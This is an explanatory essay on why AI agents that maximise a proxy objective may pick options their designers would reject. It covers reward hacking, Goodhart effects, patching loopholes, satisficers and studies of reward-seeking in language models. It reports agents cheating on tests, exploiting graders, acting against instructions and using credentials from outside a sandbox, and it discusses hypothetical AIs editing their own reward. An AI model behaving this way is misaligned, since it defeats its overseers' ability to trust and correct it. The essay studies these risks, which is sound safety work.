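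1. The proxy objective peaks at an option that the designers would reject.
2. The agent's search reaches that option.
3. The agent ranks options by the proxy alone.
4. The agent takes the option at the top of its ranking.

Yudkowsky doesn't divide the argument this way, but he names two assumptions behind it. One is that human values are complex. If a short formula could capture them fully, the highest-scoring option would be what people wanted. The other is the orthogonality thesis, which here means that a maximiser won't tend to pursue what its designers meant unless somebody builds that tendency in.

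### Three agents meet a new option

Suppose an agent has three familiar options, which score 10, 12 and 15 on the proxy and are worth that much to the designers. Then a fourth option appears that scores 100 but is worth nothing to them. The table shows what three agents do before and after the fourth option appears.

| Agent | Option taken | Average proxy score | Average worth to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
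| Maximiser | 15, then 100 | 15 → 100 | 15 → 0 |
| Agent that accepts anything scoring 12 or more | 12 or 15, then 12, 15 or 100 | 13.5 → 42.3 | 13.5 → 9 |
| Fixed policy | 15, then 15 | 15 → 15 | 15 → 15 |

The second agent looks at the options in random order and takes the first acceptable one, so it picks the new option a third of the time. If its threshold were 20, it would have found nothing acceptable before the new option was added, and would now take that option every time.

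The last row applies if training had settled on the option worth 15 and the new option doesn't resemble anything the policy was trained to take. The policy would make the same choice if the new option scored −100. Anyone who watched only the proxy would conclude that the maximiser had improved most.

### Does the proxy peak at a bad option?

Where the peak lies depends on the objective and the available options, so it is the same for every agent in the table. Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a bad peak comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that maximising one thing tends to push everything left unconstrained to an extreme. For example, maximising an objective that counts only people's safety would leave them no freedom.

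*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true objective. The paper shows that leaving some terms out of the true objective usually doesn't produce such a proxy. In the table, the proxy is unhackable until the fourth option is added, because score and worth are equal for the other three.

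However, a proxy can be hackable even when its highest-scoring option is harmless. If the worthless option scored 14 instead of 100, an agent could still raise its score and destroy all the worth by moving to it from the option that scores 12. But the highest-scoring option would be the harmless one, which scores 15.

Bad proxies often come from confusing means with ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy note in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a step towards it. Passing tests is a step towards working software, so a program that doesn't work can still get full marks if it is scored by the number of tests it passes.

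A broader argument, extremal Goodhart, is named after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. A slightly wrong objective may closely track the right one within a limited set of options. Extreme optimisation searches far beyond that set, where the two may no longer be correlated. If they are not, the option it selects would be worth no more, on average, than one picked at random.

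Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, points out that this argument doesn't prove that every slightly wrong objective leads to disaster, because it leaves open when and why the correlation between proxy score and worth breaks down. If the two followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, an option scoring four standard deviations above average would have an expected worth two standard deviations above average, and expected worth would keep rising with the score. The argument therefore needs a correlation that fails at the extremes, as it does for the option that scores 100.

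Carlsmith also applies the argument to people, whose values differ too. If every small difference were ruinous under extreme optimisation, one person's ideal future would be nearly worthless to most others. One reply is that people have similar bodies, genes and cultures, which they don't share with AI systems. Carlsmith answers that nobody has shown these similarities are enough to avoid the problem, since the argument applies to differences of any size. If human differences turn out to be tolerable, that may help show how exact an AI's objective needs to be.

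Many of the tests that language-model agents face are marked pass or fail, so honest work and a copied answer can earn the same top score. An agent may still favour copying because, as Yudkowsky explains, an agent that maximises its chance of success has a reason to prefer the more certain method. If honest work passes 70% of the time and copying passes 99% of the time, their expected scores are 0.70 and 0.99.

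### Does the agent's search reach it?

A fixed policy usually fails this condition, although it may take a new option that resembles something familiar, as the grid-cell agent did. Language-model agents can meet it, but many did not use even a complete solution that was plainly visible to them.

However, training is also a search, and it can find a loophole that the finished policy would never have found. If an exploring agent tries a certain loophole in one of every 1,000 episodes on average, the chance that it never tries it in 10,000 episodes is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. Once reward has reinforced the loophole, a policy with frozen weights can keep exploiting it indefinitely without evaluating anything. The well-known boat that went in circles to collect points learned its loophole this way.

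Language models can also have such habits. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about how it will be graded. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes separate names for two things that people often confuse. In "misspecified-reward exploitation", training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function scores it highly. In "task gaming", a model cheats on a task that it receives in its context. A fixed policy can easily exploit a misspecified reward, but cheating through a loophole that is new to the agent usually requires some ability to evaluate options during use.

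A policy that tends to ignore new options can still be unsafe. It may already exploit an old loophole, and it may also ignore changes that make its habits dangerous. For example, a policy with frozen weights that has learned to walk across harmless lava will keep doing so if the lava becomes deadly but looks the same.

### Do trained agents pursue their reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning will probably not make reward, the obvious candidate for the proxy, their main goal. He imagines a person who presses a button to reward an agent whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it. Those computations are about trash and cans, so the agent comes to pursue trash and cans.

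The agent might later learn that the button controls its training. Pressing the button would bring reward, but nothing in the agent's history has strengthened a desire to press it. A sufficiently far-sighted agent might avoid the button, because pressing it would train the agent to care about buttons and so put away less trash.

Turner counts an agent as a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the policy with the highest reward, but Turner argues that their conditions don't hold in the real world, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

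Even if Turner is right about reward, an agent might take some other goal to an extreme. An agent that valued only the amount of trash in cans could start producing trash. Turner separately objects that a capable agent need not search all possible plans for the one an evaluator rates highest. Such a search would favour plans that fool the evaluator. A person who thinks of a few plans and chooses the best one also relies on evaluations, but isn't trying to find whatever would produce the highest possible evaluation.

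The more plans an agent compares, the more likely it is to choose a badly overrated one. Suppose one plan in a million is worthless but gets an enormous rating. An agent that compares three random plans has a 0.0003% chance of considering such a plan, while an agent that compares a million has a 63% chance and will choose the plan if it finds one. Difficult problems may require a wide search, which is the weak point in Turner's objection.

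Turner's 2022 argument also has a limited scope. Turner added a note in 2023 to explain that it addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't learn a model of the environment. But even these methods can produce a policy that seeks reward during use, as RL² showed with a recurrent network.

For example, suppose a good lever pays out 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that somebody has just swapped them. Each failure of the supposedly good lever multiplies the odds of a swap by nine. The odds rise from about 0.01 to 0.8 after two failures in a row and 7.4 after three. After training on many such swaps, a network with frozen weights could change levers after the third failure. In this narrow setting, it would be reasonable to say that the policy is looking for reward.

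### Evidence on reward-seeking in language models

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, tested how much a language model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's output in training or testing. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on artificial documents such as news articles and textbook passages. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain style of Python code and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

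The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the style:

grader gap = rate(grader wants it, authority doesn't) − rate(authority wants it, grader doesn't)

For example, if the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second used it 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 percentage points. The gap would be zero for a model that followed neither party and negative for one that followed the other authority. The design helps rule out the possibility that the documents merely made one style more familiar.

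The researchers applied this to a series of checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The gap tended to grow during the run, while the model's preferences between the other authorities changed less and stayed near zero. On honesty tests, a late checkpoint's behaviour depended far more than an early checkpoint's on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one of these tests, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task.

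A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit loopholes served as a check. On one coding style, its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

This is evidence against the view that training by reward leaves a model indifferent to reward. It doesn't show that the model ranks options by the grader's score alone. Most of the measurements involve harmless choices of coding style, and a model can more often choose the option the grader favors while still giving weight to other things. Højmark and colleagues also use a looser standard than Turner's, counting a model as reward-seeking even if it pursues the grader's approval as a means to another goal.

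One of their examples does come close to Turner's standard. A late checkpoint answered 4 when it was asked for a random odd number and given a stray block of data indicating that the grader rewarded even numbers.

Turner acknowledged that his essay didn't analyse models that learn from text before reinforcement learning. Such a model already has a concept of reward, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

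### Agents that plan with a learned model

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is most worried about a type of agent that Turner's 2022 argument doesn't directly address. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) expects a future "brain-like" AI that learns a model of the world, uses it to make plans, and keeps learning while in use. Its desires would come from a reward function written in code. Byrnes therefore expects the "literal genie" problem to return, in which an AI follows a specification literally rather than as intended.

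In such an agent, a learned value function estimates how good each plan is, so the agent can misrank plans even if the reward function is right. Byrnes thinks continued learning corrects most of these errors. The correction comes too late for an irreversible plan, such as one that edits the agent's own reward function, and it doesn't happen for things the agent deliberately avoids trying.

This agent best fits the last three conditions. It can consider options it has never tried, ranks them by a single learned score, and looks for the highest-scoring one. Byrnes (2026) describes how an innocent objective can become dangerous in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to maximise the probability that the human is happy, and forcibly drugging the human is one way to do that.

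Byrnes supports this with the experience of people who built planning and reinforcement-learning agents before language models became dominant, and with published collections of loopholes that such agents found. But the agents Byrnes forecasts don't exist yet. Byrnes says today's reinforcement-learning algorithms do well in settings such as chess and Pac-Man and fail in many others, so the forecast depends on a future breakthrough.

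### Language models and the literal genie

According to Byrnes, language models are different because they get nearly all their abilities from imitating human text. In an invented example, the chance that a model writes a correct proof starts at 10^−50. It rises to 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining therefore accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in this increase. A model that finds its plans by imitation will mostly make the kinds of plans people make and show some of the same restraint.

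But the last few factors may matter most for edge instantiation. An increase from 0.1% to 30%, though small on this scale, could turn a loophole a model hardly ever uses into one it uses regularly. Byrnes also believes that reinforcement learning on checkable problems has made models more inclined to lie and cheat.

In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) are more hopeful. They emphasise that people can state a language-model agent's goals in ordinary language and that the agent stores those goals in a readable form. An agent asked to fill a cauldron can take into account that nobody wants a flooded workshop, which a score based on the amount of water leaves out.

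An agent can understand an instruction without giving it priority. In Vaid's experiments, nearly all the gpt-5.6-luna agents that saw an accepted cheat then cheated against their instructions, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Whether a language-model agent ranks options by the proxy alone therefore seems to depend on the model and its context.

### Blocking one bad option at a time

Arbital's wiki page *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why forbidding a bad option may not work. In its example, an AI has the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with chores, but as it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for that, so it plans to use cocaine instead. They penalise every known drug, and it sets out to invent a new one. After further patches, it plans to pay other people to administer the heroin, and then to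 run an advertising campaign for it.

Each patch changes the objective from U to U + P, where P is a penalty for the forbidden behaviour. The agent then finds the new maximum, which is often the unpenalised option most like the old one. Suppose the worthless option that scores 100 has 84 equally worthless close variants that score 99, 98, 97 and so on down to 16. The designers would have to forbid all 85 options before the maximiser went back to the option that scores 15.

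Arbital gives three conditions for the problem. The AI must be searching for something that meets a criterion, so that blocking one answer leads it to another. The domain must be too rich for the designers to list all the alternatives, unlike tic-tac-toe, where they could check every square. And the AI must lack a complete specification of what the designers want. A chess program doesn't meet this last condition, because the rules define a win exactly.

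A fixed policy responds to a block differently. If somebody disables the maze agent's forward button, the policy takes whichever remaining action has the highest probability, whether or not that action is useful. But if the developers add the penalty and resume training, the training process can search for the nearest unblocked strategy. Something similar happened with the models that learned to exploit regulations. As researchers closed each loophole, further training found others.

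In a discussion below the Arbital page, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agrees with most of this but thinks it unlikely that anyone will build a system that maximises an explicit objective minus a list of penalties, because the design so obviously fails. Yudkowsky replies that they may really disagree about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich set of options. Christiano had in mind agents that take actions an overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky expects that these agents would also include a maximising step once somebody worked out the details.

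Another response is to have the AI learn from the pattern of patches. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Armstrong asks whether an AI could infer, from enough examples, other restrictions people would want, such as a ban on imprisoning small children. This is unlikely to work, according to Arbital, because people's values have too many dimensions for a few examples to cover. The objection is somewhat weaker for language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about what people would object to. It is still difficult to make the agent act on this knowledge when the proxy favours something else.

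### Is it safer to stop at good enough?

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why an agent that settles for a good-enough result might still choose an extreme one. Suppose an agent scores 1 if a cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. This goal is modest, but an agent that maximises its expected score can still raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron.

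A true satisficer would accept any plan with, say, a 99.9% chance of success, including flooding the workshop. If any earlier stage of the agent's thinking puts that plan first, perhaps because it takes up less disk space, the satisficer will accept it.

The satisficer might also build a maximiser to do the job for it. *Can we just make it lazy?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to a lazy person who creates a harder-working mind to take over all their work. Once an AI is clever enough, building such a mind may be as easy as doing the job directly.

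These arguments show that stopping at good enough doesn't guarantee safety, but they don't show that a satisficer will usually go to extremes. How often it does depends on how it comes up with its options. The satisficer in the table took the bad option a third of the time because all the options were equally likely to come up. Suppose a language model instead proposes the options that score 10, 12, 15 and 100 with probabilities of 40%, 35%, 24% and 1%, and keeps proposing until one scores at least 12. It would choose the bad option with probability 0.01 / (0.35 + 0.24 + 0.01), or about 1.7%.

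This protection disappears when the familiar options stop working and only the bad option is good enough, because the agent then keeps searching until it finds it. The BrowseComp and o1-preview cases fit this pattern, since the models looked for another way only after the usual one had failed. An agent that stops at the first workable plan may therefore look safe on easy tasks but take extreme options on hard or impossible ones.

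Yudkowsky's main proposed solutions would each remove one of the conditions. An agent could value everything that people value, so that the maximum of its goal was no longer a bad outcome. It could prefer to avoid large effects on the world, so that the proxy was no longer its only criterion. Or it could limit its optimisation at every stage of its thinking, so that no stage pushed towards an extreme. When Yudkowsky wrote the page, nobody knew how to build any of these agents.

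### Does wider search bring stricter maximisation?

Edge instantiation gets worse as agents become more general, because they can reach more options, and as they become more single-minded. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, Gillen and Barnett (2024) expect these two changes to happen together. They argue that an AI capable of difficult and novel science will be approximately consequentialist, meaning that its behaviour is well described as choosing actions to bring about an outcome. People have to specify such tasks by their outcomes, and the AI has to reach those outcomes despite unforeseen obstacles.

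Gillen adds in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* that an agent with long-term plans has an incentive to remove goals that apply only in certain contexts. For example, a person who refuses free money on Tuesdays will regret it on Wednesday and try to change. Gillen doesn't know how strong this incentive is and thinks it varies from case to case.

Byrnes believes that superintelligence will require the full power of consequentialism, whether it comes from modified language models or something else. Byrnes asks readers to imagine millions of AIs sealed in a box for thousands of years. To progress as human civilisation has, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that they would have to select ideas by their results, and that over the centuries this selection would dilute whatever they had absorbed from human text.

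A commenter on the 2026 essay objected that people have made this kind of progress without being ruthless, and that an AI that imitated people well enough might learn their way of inventing things along with their social instincts. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a person who has learned a subject, but not how the person learned it, at least not in a way that carries over to new subjects. The commenter guessed that developers who got past this limitation would probably create a ruthless agent by accident.

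Byrnes is not committed to the strictest form of maximisation, however. An agent can care about outcomes and also about how it acts, as a person may care about being a good friend. Byrnes considers three arguments that only preferences about outcomes will survive:

- Purely outcome-driven AIs will outcompete the rest. Byrnes answers that an AI could be driven enough to prevent rivals from arising without being purely so. The mathematician John von Neumann was not a pure consequentialist, and a million fast copies of von Neumann would be formidable.
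- When an AI reflects on its preferences, those about outcomes will crush the others. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or overstated. A sincere friend doesn't treat friendship as a rule to get around, but puts intelligence and creativity into it.
- Training selects for the highest reward, and in the limit a pure pursuer of reward gets the most. Byrnes takes this seriously for brain-like AI under the usual kinds of reward function, but thinks that a different kind could avoid it.

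Byrnes had written that Yudkowsky expected pure consequentialism. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 2* disputed this, and Byrnes added a note saying he might have misread Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require pure consequentialism, since a single maximising stage may be enough. But a preference about how to act could stop the agent from carrying out the plan that stage ranks highest.

Suppose a wider search raises an agent's chance of finding a bad option from 10% to 90%, and the agent takes such an option 20% of the time when it finds one. The overall risk rises from 2% to 18%. To bring it back to 2%, the developers would have to reduce the agent's chance of taking a bad option it has found from 20% to about 2.2%.

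Changes of that size seem possible in current models. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox 92% less often than Mythos 5. It is skilled at finding software flaws, so a weaker search is unlikely to explain the drop, although the model may have suspected it was being tested. The o3 checkpoints moved in the opposite direction when training focused on capabilities alone. Current language models can therefore be capable without being single-minded, depending on their training. This doesn't answer Gillen, Barnett and Byrnes, whose arguments concern agents that work on much harder problems for much longer.

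Developers can also add maximisation from outside the model. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, argues that much of the traditional case for AI catastrophe comes from confusion about reward, but still worries about people turning AI models into agentic systems. Suppose a model uses a loophole in only 1% of its answers. If a program samples 500 answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of them uses the loophole. If the loophole scores highest, the program will choose an answer that uses it, even though the model usually answers without it.
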